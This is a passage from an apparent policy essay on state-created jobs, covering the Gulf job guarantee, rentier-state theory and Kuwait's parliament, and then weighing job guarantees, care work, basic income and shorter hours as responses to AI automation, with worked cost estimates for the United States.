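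State jobs are also very secure. In Zawya's *Kuwaitization to cost the govt 33bln annually*, a Kuwaiti economist says the government rarely fires Kuwaitis, however little they produce, except in extreme cases such as fraud.

Kuwait comes closest to giving citizens a legal right to these jobs. Article 41 of its constitution gives every Kuwaiti a right to work, but it requires the state only to endeavor to make work available. Al-Salim, an investment consultant, argues that the constitution guarantees the jobs, according to Basic Income Today's *New policy paper in Kuwait proposes that a high universal basic income*, but this seems too strong. In practice, the Gulf guarantee has been a custom that rulers kept up while they could afford it.

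Rulers offered more jobs and higher pay when they felt threatened. In early 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia promised 60,000 new posts in its interior ministry, and Oman promised citizens 50,000 jobs. Qatar had seen no serious protests, but that September it raised the basic pay of civilian state employees by 60 percent.

### Is it the job or the salary?

State employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector workers, according to research that Chan and colleagues review. They treat this as evidence that state-provided jobs are compatible with high wellbeing, but warn that unusually good pay and light workloads may inflate the result. The comparison also covers Arab countries in general, most of which are much poorer than Kuwait.

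*Public Sector Work and Happiness* (2026) uses the answers of 124,541 people to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Public employees in the survey seem to be happier largely because they are more satisfied with their finances, and to a lesser extent because more of them belong to unions. The link between public work and wellbeing was strongest among low-income government workers in low-income countries. It may therefore be fairly weak in the Gulf, where neither state employees nor the countries themselves have low incomes.

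Studies within the Gulf don't settle whether having a government job makes people more satisfied. *The Age-Well-Being Paradox in the Public Sector*, by Badri, Alkhaili and colleagues, analyzed data from 51,638 government employees in Abu Dhabi. Income and job satisfaction were the strongest predictors of how satisfied people were early in their careers, while health and social ties mattered more later. But everyone in the study had a government job, so it can't compare them with people who didn't.

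*The Subjective Wellbeing of Emirati Youth* finds that unemployment is associated with loneliness and depression in the Emirates too, even though families there are often well off. Yet unemployed young people seemed to enjoy life more than those who combined a job with study. The German interviews with people in one-euro jobs also found that satisfaction with life and enjoyment of the day don't always go together.

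Evidence that state employees are idle comes mostly from people who want to change the system. In 2016 Saudi Arabia's civil service minister, Khaled al-Araj, caused an outcry by saying on television that state employees did no more than an hour's work a day. Al-Salim writes of "fictitious" jobs. *Redefining the social contract*, a report by the consultancy Strategy&, blames overstaffing for sluggish administration and wasted talent. These critics may exaggerate, and none of them measured how employees felt about having little to do.

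A job with light duties can still be valuable to the person who holds it. In the British survey data, even a few hours a week in an ordinary job was associated with better mental health. A Kuwaiti clerk with an hour's work a day still has colleagues, a routine and a respectable answer when people ask what he does. But he also has a high salary, long afternoons at home and almost complete job security, and any of these could explain his satisfaction. Only a comparison with people who receive cash without a job, like the one in the Rohingya trial, could show how much the job itself contributes.

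### Why young people wait

Many young citizens have preferred unemployment to a private-sector job. Chan and colleagues report that youth unemployment in the region was often voluntary, because people were waiting for government jobs.

An invented example shows why waiting can make sense. Suppose a graduate can earn 600 dinars a month in a private job now, or wait two years for a chance at a state job that pays 1,200. Suppose also that taking the private job means giving up that chance. Over ten years:

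Take the private job now = 600 × 120 months = 72,000 dinars

Wait and get the state job = 1,200 × 96 months = 115,200 dinars

Wait, fail, and then take a private job = 600 × 96 months = 57,600 dinars

On average, waiting for a state job is worth it if the graduate has more than a one in four chance of getting it. The government could therefore close half or more of its vacancies without persuading graduates to stop waiting. Waiting is easier for graduates whose parents can support them.

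The calculation includes only money, but two years at home may also deprive the graduate of some of the latent benefits of work. The loneliness among unemployed Emiratis suggests that this loss is real. A guarantee can thus cause some of the unemployment it is meant to prevent if its jobs are much better than ordinary ones and there aren't enough of them. Austria's MAGMA gave people little reason to wait, because it paid modest wages and had enough places.

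### Does oil money buy consent?

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from producing something. Rentier-state theory holds that rulers who live on rents don't need their citizens' taxes and so don't have to grant them representation. They can also use the money to buy off demands for change, according to Gray's summary of the theory in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*. Government jobs are thought to be the main way Gulf rulers do this.

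Some evidence supports the theory. A 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries around the world and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. The Gulf monarchies have also been durable. Winckler (2024), in *Numbers Increasing Dependency Decreasing*, contrasts their stability with the record of Libya, Algeria and Iraq, which also depend on oil, and attributes much of that stability to the monarchies' employment and migration policies.

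One of Herb's objections to the statistical work is that early studies, including Ross's, measured oil exports as a share of the economy, which partly reflects poverty. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 per person from oil. If the poorer one earns another $1,000 per person from everything else and the richer one earns $19,000, oil makes up 50 percent of the poorer country's income but 5 percent of the richer one's. The poorer country looks ten times as dependent on oil, but poverty may be the reason it is undemocratic.

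Researchers have tried to avoid such problems by following countries over time. Liou and Musgrave used synthetic controls to study seven countries that became major oil earners after the 1973 price shock. Algeria behaved as rentier-state theory predicts, but Ecuador and Nigeria did not clearly do so.

Even where oil keeps rulers in power, it may not do so by winning consent. Herb lists several possible explanations, including that citizens are content with their rulers and that oil pays for stronger security forces. Saudi Arabia's 60,000 interior ministry posts could have served both purposes, by giving young men salaries and the king more police.

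Oil wealth alone doesn't make rulers generous. Equatorial Guinea earns nearly as much from oil per person as some Gulf states, yet its ruling family has largely neglected the population. *From Rents to Welfare* compares countries worldwide and argues that oil-rich governments provide more welfare when they face opponents who could seize central power. The promises of 2011 fit this pattern. If this pattern holds generally, rulers who don't need their citizens' labor or taxes share wealth with them mainly when ignoring them is dangerous. Some people fear that rulers won't need anyone's labor or taxes if AI creates most wealth.

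### Kuwait's parliament

Critics of the theory often point to Kuwait. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) reports that oil supplied over 90 percent of the government's income in 2008, but 70 percent of voters turned out for that year's parliamentary election, and members of parliament questioned ministers about possible corruption. *A Primer to Social Conflict in Kuwait* (2019) examines votes on economic laws between 2006 and 2012 and finds that social groups had different interests to defend, depending on what kind of benefits the government used to win them over.

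Kuwaitis used their parliament to protect the system of state jobs. Herb notes that a new private business brings them little, because it pays hardly any tax and mostly hires foreigners. Their representatives therefore had no reason to accept sacrifices to help private companies grow. Emiratis had little say in policy, and their rulers pursued growth that suited the ruling family and other large investors. As a result, the Emirates diversified their economy much further than Kuwait did.

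Kuwaitis could vote against the arrangement and didn't, which is some of the best evidence that citizens valued it. But people could want to keep a state salary without accepting the ruler who paid it, and many of the politicians who defended those salaries spent their careers opposing the government.

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament a few weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Supporters of rentier-state theory can reasonably say that he could do this because he didn't need parliament to approve taxes. But earlier emirs had suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, and it returned both times. Kuwait depended on oil revenue throughout, so oil alone can't explain why its rulers tolerated an assertive parliament in some years and not in others.

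### When the jobs ran short

Fast-growing populations were already making the guarantee more expensive when oil prices crashed in 2014. Hertog (2023), in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*, reports that young people in Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman have lost the virtual guarantee of a state job that their parents had. Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates have more money per citizen and can keep hiring for longer, though he expects them to face similar difficulties eventually.

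Saudi Arabia has tried to move its citizens into private-sector jobs. It sets quotas under which a firm with 100 employees should now have at least 30 Saudis. In January 2025 it also introduced a "golden handshake" to encourage state employees to leave. According to Freer (2021), it has raised energy prices and brought in a value-added tax, while paying cash to lower-income citizens through the Citizens Account program.

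A quota for hiring citizens doesn't necessarily end created work. If an employer hires a Saudi only to meet the quota and a foreigner to do the job, the employer, rather than the state, is paying for a surplus post.

Citizens may also consider the available jobs beneath them. The Emirates wants Emiratis to make up 10 percent of the workforce at companies with at least 50 staff by the end of 2026. In December 2022 a company trying to comply advertised for Emiratis to make sandwiches at Subway. People called the offer an insult, and prosecutors began investigating the advertisement. A researcher in the Emirates told DW that the anger was partly an indirect criticism of the government's policy. The researcher asked not to be named because criticizing the government there can be dangerous. That danger is also a reason to doubt any survey in which Gulf citizens praise their rulers.

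Hvidt (2019), in *The Gulf state / Dubai is the 'social contract' changing?*, observes that taking state jobs away from Gulf citizens had not so far caused the serious unrest that rentier-state theory predicts. There has been some protest, and Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that citizens shut out of state jobs have become a new social class whose exclusion helps explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Some labor organizations that represent these citizens have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, although the two groups compete for the same jobs.

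Governments have also used force. MEIRSS reports that security forces in Bahrain killed at least 13 civilians in clashes during the 2011 protests. This is hard to reconcile with Winckler's view that the monarchies preserved their political systems without violent enforcement. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that authorities in Gulf states often responded with more repression when people objected to later subsidy cuts. The calm since 2014 is therefore poor evidence that citizens consented.

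Governments probably also benefited from the way they withdrew the jobs. They mostly stopped hiring young people and kept existing employees, so the people who lost out had never had a state salary and had no workplace in which to organize. When Saudi Arabia did cut existing employees' allowances in September 2016, it restored them within seven months. The government said its finances had improved, but calls for protest had also been circulating online.

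Young people have been hurt the most. They grew up expecting a kind of job that their government then stopped offering, and now compete with migrants who will accept much less. The old guarantee was, in Hertog's description, "de facto", so graduates had no law to invoke when the hiring stopped. Responsible Statecraft's *An economic transition fraught with danger for the petro-States of the Gulf* (2021) quotes a young Omani woman who had decided to leave home for a job in a more stable Gulf country, and who said that her generation was "paying the price" for past mistakes.

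In *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, Hertog (2020) proposes replacing surplus state jobs and cheap energy with an unconditional cash grant for every adult citizen. People could then take a private job without giving up their share of the oil money, and citizens the state never hired would also get a share. In *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, published by The New Arab, he calls such a payment the most "tamper-proof" way to share wealth. Officials have much less discretion over a payment that goes to everyone than over whom to hire. That may make the grant less attractive to a ruler who uses jobs to reward loyalty. Citizens would still not be secure, because a ruler who doesn't depend on their taxes or work could cut the grant as easily as he stopped hiring their children.

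## Would created work still serve its purpose if AI did most of the work?

Gulf rulers could stop hiring their citizens' children because oil and foreign workers brought in the money. Under mass automation, most governments and employers might be able to do without most people's labor. No past program has operated in those conditions, so past results are a guide to the future only if their causes would still exist.

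### What would change

Most created work has been a stopgap. The WPA closed when war production absorbed the unemployed, and Argentina's Jefes shrank as the economy grew. Some features of such programs make sense only if ordinary jobs are coming back. A low wage, for example, encourages people to leave for better jobs, but if there are none, it just keeps them poor. Under mass automation, a created job might have to last a whole working life, so it would need promotion, training and some way of dealing with people who do it badly. Kuwait's civil service is a closer model for such jobs than the WPA.

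Machines could also do many created jobs better than the people hired for them. A WPA crew could build a road that the town would otherwise have gone without. If a machine could build the road sooner, and for less than it costs to supervise the crew, the crew would only delay the road, and its members would know it. The Rohingya workers, by contrast, had reason to think their tally sheets were useful.

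Some work might keep its value because a person does it. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call such jobs "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think these jobs would survive only if customers could tell a person from a machine, still preferred the person when the machine was as good or better, and had enough money to pay. A government could meet the last condition by paying for the service itself. Visiting lonely people might then remain a useful job for a person, but driving a bus might not, especially if human drivers killed more pedestrians than automated buses did.

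The program would also have to be much larger than past ones. Jefes, at its peak, employed only about 13 percent of Argentina's labor force. A program for half the workforce would need far more supervisors and worthwhile tasks. Its jobs would also be too common to bring the prestige that a rare job may have brought in the Rohingya camps.

Crowding out would matter less, because there would be fewer ordinary jobs to lose. But created work would also lose one of its best side effects, higher private wages. India's job guarantee raised private wages because landowners had to compete for laborers. An employer who can buy a machine instead has no reason to match the government's offer.

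Finally, joblessness might become normal. Unemployment hurts people more in countries where the expectation to work is stronger, according to an analysis of 29 studies that Chan and colleagues cite. If most adults had no job, they might feel less ashamed of it, and created work would have less shame to relieve. Chan and colleagues expect this only if job losses are widespread. If AI replaced only some occupations, the expectation to work would probably persist, and people who kept their jobs might also feel worse, out of insecurity or guilt. In a recent American poll, 67 percent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Created work may therefore do the most good during a long and uneven transition, and less once few people remember a time when most adults had jobs.

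### When is it worth phasing out work?

Korinek and Juelfs, both economists, ask how a planner who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would divide up work and income. In their basic model, people value free time and any consumption beyond what they need to survive, and each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing than the one before. Work is worthwhile for someone only if an hour of it produces more than this threshold:

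Threshold = value of the first hour of free time given up ÷ value of an extra dollar

Automation affects both sides of this comparison. As machines make people richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so the threshold rises. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income above subsistence has doubled. A woman with $20,000 a year beyond her basic needs, all from sources other than work, might think a job worthwhile at anything over $10 an hour. With $40,000, she would want more than $20. Meanwhile, machines may be reducing the value of what she can produce in an hour. Once that value falls below her threshold, she is better off not working.

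The planner would have the least productive workers stop working first, because they enjoy free time as much as anyone else but produce less by giving it up. Workfare does the opposite, since it requires work from people who usually have the poorest job prospects. The planner would also give everyone the same income, so the people who had stopped working would be better off than those who hadn't.

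Korinek and Juelfs then add the things people like about their jobs, such as company or a sense of meaning. Someone who likes a job enough should keep doing it even if the output is worth nothing. That alone doesn't justify a subsidy, because a person with a basic income could choose to do the job for its own sake.

A subsidy is justified if people would otherwise work too little. This can happen when their work benefits others, for example by creating social ties or political stability. It can also happen when they underestimate how much the work would benefit them. The formula, with everything converted into dollars, is:

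Subsidy per hour = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

Suppose Rosa could help in a community kitchen, where her work is worth $4 an hour because a machine could do it for that. She values her free time at $8 an hour. The company and routine would be worth $6 an hour to her, but after months alone at home she expects them to be worth only $2. Her neighbors would gain $3 an hour from having a livelier place to meet.

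What Rosa expects to gain = $4 + $2 = $6, so she stays at home

What everyone would gain = $4 + $6 + $3 = $13, which is more than her free time is worth

Subsidy = $3 + ($6 − $2) = $7

With the subsidy, Rosa would earn $11 an hour and take the job. Even if machines became so cheap that her work was worth nothing, the job would still bring benefits of $9 an hour, and the government should pay her the full $7.

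The real numbers are hard to find because Rosa's loneliness and her neighbors' pleasure have no market price. There isn't much evidence that people underestimate the value of work. All the Rohingya who were offered a job accepted it, and many were later willing to do it unpaid, so they seem to have known its value. The best evidence that people underestimate it would be people who resisted a job and were later glad to have it. The Germans whom officials had forced into one-euro jobs were at least as satisfied with their lives as the volunteers, but there were only 35 of them.

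The formula can also produce a tax on work if work does harm. Commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours to gain status lower the status of others. People may also believe that work makes them happy when they would be happier with their families. Korinek and Juelfs point out that people disagree about which of these effects matter, and that making benefits conditional on work lets some people impose their view on others.

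### Could something else replace jobs?

Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society will eventually find better ways than jobs to provide company, purpose and stability. Their main example is retirement. Unemployment makes most people miserable, but retirement usually doesn't, partly because people see it as a reward and have customs for enjoying it. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, though early retirement seems to speed up cognitive decline. Korinek and Juelfs would therefore give everyone an unconditional basic income. They would also support jobs during the transition for people who want them, and they accept that it may take a new generation to feel at ease without work.

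The best reply uses their own idea that people may underestimate what work does for them. If Rosa underestimates how much she gets from the company at the kitchen, she will probably do the same with a choir. In Marienthal, people used the library and the clubs less after they lost their jobs, though both were free or nearly free. A wage gets people to turn up on days when they don't feel like it. The government could pay people to attend a choir, but that would also be created work.

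Still, the people of Marienthal were poor and thought they ought to be working. Retirees with secure incomes do join clubs and volunteer. People who grew up with enough money and no expectation of a job might behave more like retirees, but there is no such population to study yet. Until there is, it would be risky to abolish created work on the assumption that something better will replace it.

### Who would stay at work?

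*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey. The Indian respondents were mostly graduates and office workers, so they don't represent the country's workforce.

Respondents with jobs rated the importance of pay, benefits and seven other things they might get from work. Jacobs then classified 6,224 of them by what they valued most.

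| Main reason for valuing work | Share of those classified | Would refuse to quit for 120% of their salary | Most common plan if they lost their job but had a basic income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | Volunteering or caring for family (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | – |
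| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | – |

The second column probably overstates how many people work mainly for reasons other than money. About a third of those classified gave their top score to more than one kind of reason. Jacobs broke ties in favor of whichever reason was rarer at that score, which often put people who cared just as much about pay into a non-pay group.

A better test is whether people would quit if they still had an income. Workers in the survey considered hypothetical offers of a guaranteed income for quitting their jobs, rising in steps from 60 to 120 percent of their salary, with their benefits protected. A slight majority would quit for 80 percent, and about three quarters would for 100 percent. Yet 81 percent were satisfied with their jobs, so many people apparently like their work but would prefer to get the same money without working.

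One in five said they would rather work for their present salary than receive 120 percent of it for staying at home. Korinek and Juelfs's planner would never phase out these people's work. This preference was about as common among low earners as among high earners.

These results can be reconciled with the behavior of lottery winners, most of whom kept working. Lottery winners keep their prize whatever they do, so their salary is extra money, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to quit to get the guaranteed income. The question was also hypothetical, and some people may have refused because they didn't trust the guarantee. Jacobs tested whether people were holding out for future pay rises and found that the youngest workers, who have the most rises ahead of them, asked for the least.

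The respondents were also thinking about their own jobs, which they had often chosen. A nurse who would turn down 120 percent of her salary to give up nursing might gladly take 60 percent to avoid working on a street-cleaning crew. The survey is therefore better evidence for protecting jobs that people love than for creating new ones.

In Britain, Jacobs also asked whether people thought the economic and political system was rigged to serve the rich and powerful. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to agree. The link was moderate and appeared in all four groups, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Workers who expected AI to replace their own job were not clearly more likely to agree. That may be because many people who expect to be replaced are not worried about it. Among people in the four countries who expected to be replaced and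 valued work mainly for purpose, company or status, about half thought AI would increase the number of jobs in their industry.

The survey can't show which belief came first, because people who already think the system is rigged may expect AI to be used against workers. In the four countries, people who expected harm to their industry did not show more support for right-wing or populist parties, and in two of the groups they showed less. But if the anger is about what happens to a whole trade, a public job for each displaced worker may not remove it.

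### Jobs without bargaining power

The planner in Korinek and Juelfs's model shares what the machines produce because they assume it cares about everyone. Real governments have other motives. They have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and employers have needed labor, so workers could win concessions by threatening to stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they can't function without human participation. They expect that pressure to weaken as AI replaces people, even without a sudden takeover by machines.

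Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar danger in their 2025 essays, "The Intelligence Curse". They compare AI to oil, which according to rentier-state theory frees rulers from depending on their citizens. They argue that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people once they have machines to do the work.

Created work doesn't restore this bargaining power, because the government pays for the jobs and can usually do without the output. The WPA strikes of 1939, for example, didn't persuade Congress to change its rule on hours. People in created jobs have more influence when somebody relies on their work. Hungarian mayors gave good public workers favors and flexible hours because they needed those workers to run the village, but they wouldn't have to if machines could do the same work.

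People without jobs can also gain influence through disruption. Argentina's piqueteros had no labor to withhold, so they blocked roads, and for years governments gave them places on works programs in return. But this works only if a government is unwilling or unable to clear the roads. Machines could make clearing them easier too, since they can follow orders without the sympathy a police officer may feel for the protesters.

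Votes offer a more regular form of influence. Pensioners have little labor to withhold, yet politicians in many democracies are wary of cutting their pensions, though some of this protection may come from workers who expect to draw a pension themselves. Kuwaitis used their parliament to protect state jobs for decades, although the economy didn't depend on their work. But the emir dissolved parliament in 2024, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that whoever controls an automated economy would also gain influence over politics.

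A statutory right to work can slow a government's withdrawal of created work, as India's did for 20 years, but a parliamentary majority can repeal it. A constitutional right would be harder to remove, though a cautious government might word it as loosely as Kuwait's.

Owning shares might protect people better, because shares pay their owner whether or not anyone needs the owner's labor. At present, it would protect very few people. Korinek and Juelfs report that 47 percent of American families own no shares, even indirectly, and that the median family's wealth equals about two years of income. They describe a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for large companies to give shares to a public fund that would pay every citizen each year. A government could still raid the fund, but that would take money from every voter at once, whereas cuts to a works program leave most voters unaffected.

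None of these protections works against a government that ignores the law. But they show that people can have political power without being needed as workers, and that a job alone does not give them that power. The protections would probably be easier to win before mass automation, while workers can still threaten to strike.

### Choice and dependence

Chan and colleagues draw a related lesson from marriage, where depending on someone else's money can be comfortable for years and still leave a person with no good way out. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. Among couples who divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent, partly because many women gave up paid work to raise children.

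A created job can put people in the same position. The woman in Gyöngyöspata who fed her family on public work earned her money, but she couldn't risk offending the mayor. Chan and colleagues recommend protecting people's ability to choose during and after the move away from work. They also suggest offering a range of activities, including state jobs and volunteering, because people get structure and purpose in different ways.

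They conclude that a basic income is valuable but "highly insufficient", which is a reasonable inference from their evidence that people lose more than money when they lose work. But they left trials of basic income out of their review, so their conclusion doesn't account for the German pilot, in which unconditional cash improved people's sense of purpose. Money from the government also doesn't always make people more dependent, since a payment that no official can withhold gives workers the means to refuse a bad job, including a created one.

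### The options

Four kinds of policy might replace some of what people would lose.

In September 2026, Ayanna Pressley, a congresswoman from Massachusetts, reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee. Her office's press release, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), describes an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who wants one. The federal government would fund the program and communities would help run it, with jobs in fields such as child care, public transit and environmental protection. Workers would get health care and union rights. Pressley's office also predicts that the guarantee would push low-wage employers to improve their own jobs, but that would happen only while those employers still needed workers.

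Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, has favored expanding care and service jobs. These jobs are among the most likely to keep their value under automation, because many people may still want a person to look after their children or sit with them when they are ill. But someone who takes care work only because nothing else is available may do it badly, which would harm children and patients. A government that relied on care jobs would have to be able to turn applicants away and offer them something else.

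In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose using the productivity gains from AI to pay for a job guarantee. They prefer this to a basic income, which they say risks creating a "meaning vacuum", but they cite no trial to support that claim, and their list of policies also includes a basic income. Korinek and Juelfs prefer a basic income that starts small now and rises automatically as the share of national income that doesn't come from labor grows.

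Shorter working hours would spread the remaining ordinary jobs among more people. If machines took over 80 percent of the work in a 40-hour week, everybody could in principle work eight hours a week, which is within the range that improved mental health in the British survey data. Sharing the work would also leave more people doing work that an employer needs, so more of them would keep some bargaining power. In practice, though, the remaining work might require skills that most people don't have. A former truck driver, for example, couldn't take over four fifths of a surgeon's work.

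| Option | Past evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job guarantee | Austria's pilot improved wellbeing; India's guarantee reduced violence where officials delivered the work | Whether the benefits would last if nobody could move on to an ordinary job |
| Care and service jobs | The CWA's teachers kept rural schools open; South Africa hired hundreds of thousands of school assistants | Whether people would still want human help when machines were better |
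| Basic income or AI dividend | Cash improved wellbeing in Germany but did little for depression in the Rohingya camps | How people would use the money if they had never expected to work |
| Shorter hours | A few hours of work a week improved mental health in Britain | Whether enough people could do the work that remained |

The best reason to prefer jobs to a dividend is how they benefit the people who hold them. The evidence on social order gives less reason to prefer them. In the American cities and in Liberia, income or the prospect of it seems to have mattered most, and a dividend could provide both.

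Created jobs also carry a political risk that a universal payment largely avoids, as Hungary's mayors showed. A government that chooses jobs over cash should therefore have to explain who would control the hiring list.

### What 30 million jobs would cost

Suppose the United States created 30 million full-time jobs at $25 an hour, enough for more than a sixth of its labor force:

30 million people × $25 × 40 hours × 52 weeks = $1.56 trillion a year

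Each worker would earn $52,000, and the program would also need managers, tools and materials. If these took up a fifth of the budget, roughly as they did in the CWA, the total would be about $1.95 trillion. The government would recover some of that in taxes and lower spending on benefits. Austria recovered most of its costs this way, but it had been paying unemployed people more generous benefits than most Americans get.

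Giving the same 30 million people $52,000 each without requiring work would also cost $1.56 trillion. Requiring work would add $390 billion, or $13,000 per worker per year. Created work would justify that extra cost only if its output and psychological benefits together were worth more. Nobody has estimated the psychological benefits for a rich country well enough to know whether they are.

A basic income for everyone would cost more than the created jobs but give each person much less. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. It would cost about $4 trillion a year, more than twice as much as the jobs. The comparison changes as more people lose work. With 100 million created jobs, wages alone would cost $5.2 trillion, and there would be little point in deciding who needed help because nearly everybody would.

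Taxes on wages couldn't pay for either policy once most people stopped earning ordinary wages. Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing land, pollution and the windfall gains of those who profit most from automation. If AI made the economy several times larger, $2 trillion might be easy to afford. The difficulty would be political, because the owners of the machines would be paying for people whose work they no longer needed.

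A cheaper version would combine a small job with a small income. Suppose the same 30 million people worked eight hours a week at $25 an hour and also received $1,000 a month unconditionally. The wages would cost $312 billion a year and the payments $360 billion, for a total of $672 billion before overheads. Each person would get $22,400 a year, less than half of what the full-time job paid, so most of the saving would come from leaving people poorer. But if the British findings apply to created jobs, these workers would get most of the psychological benefit of working full time. They would also be harder to intimidate, because a supervisor who fired them could take away the $10,400 in wages but not the other $12,000.
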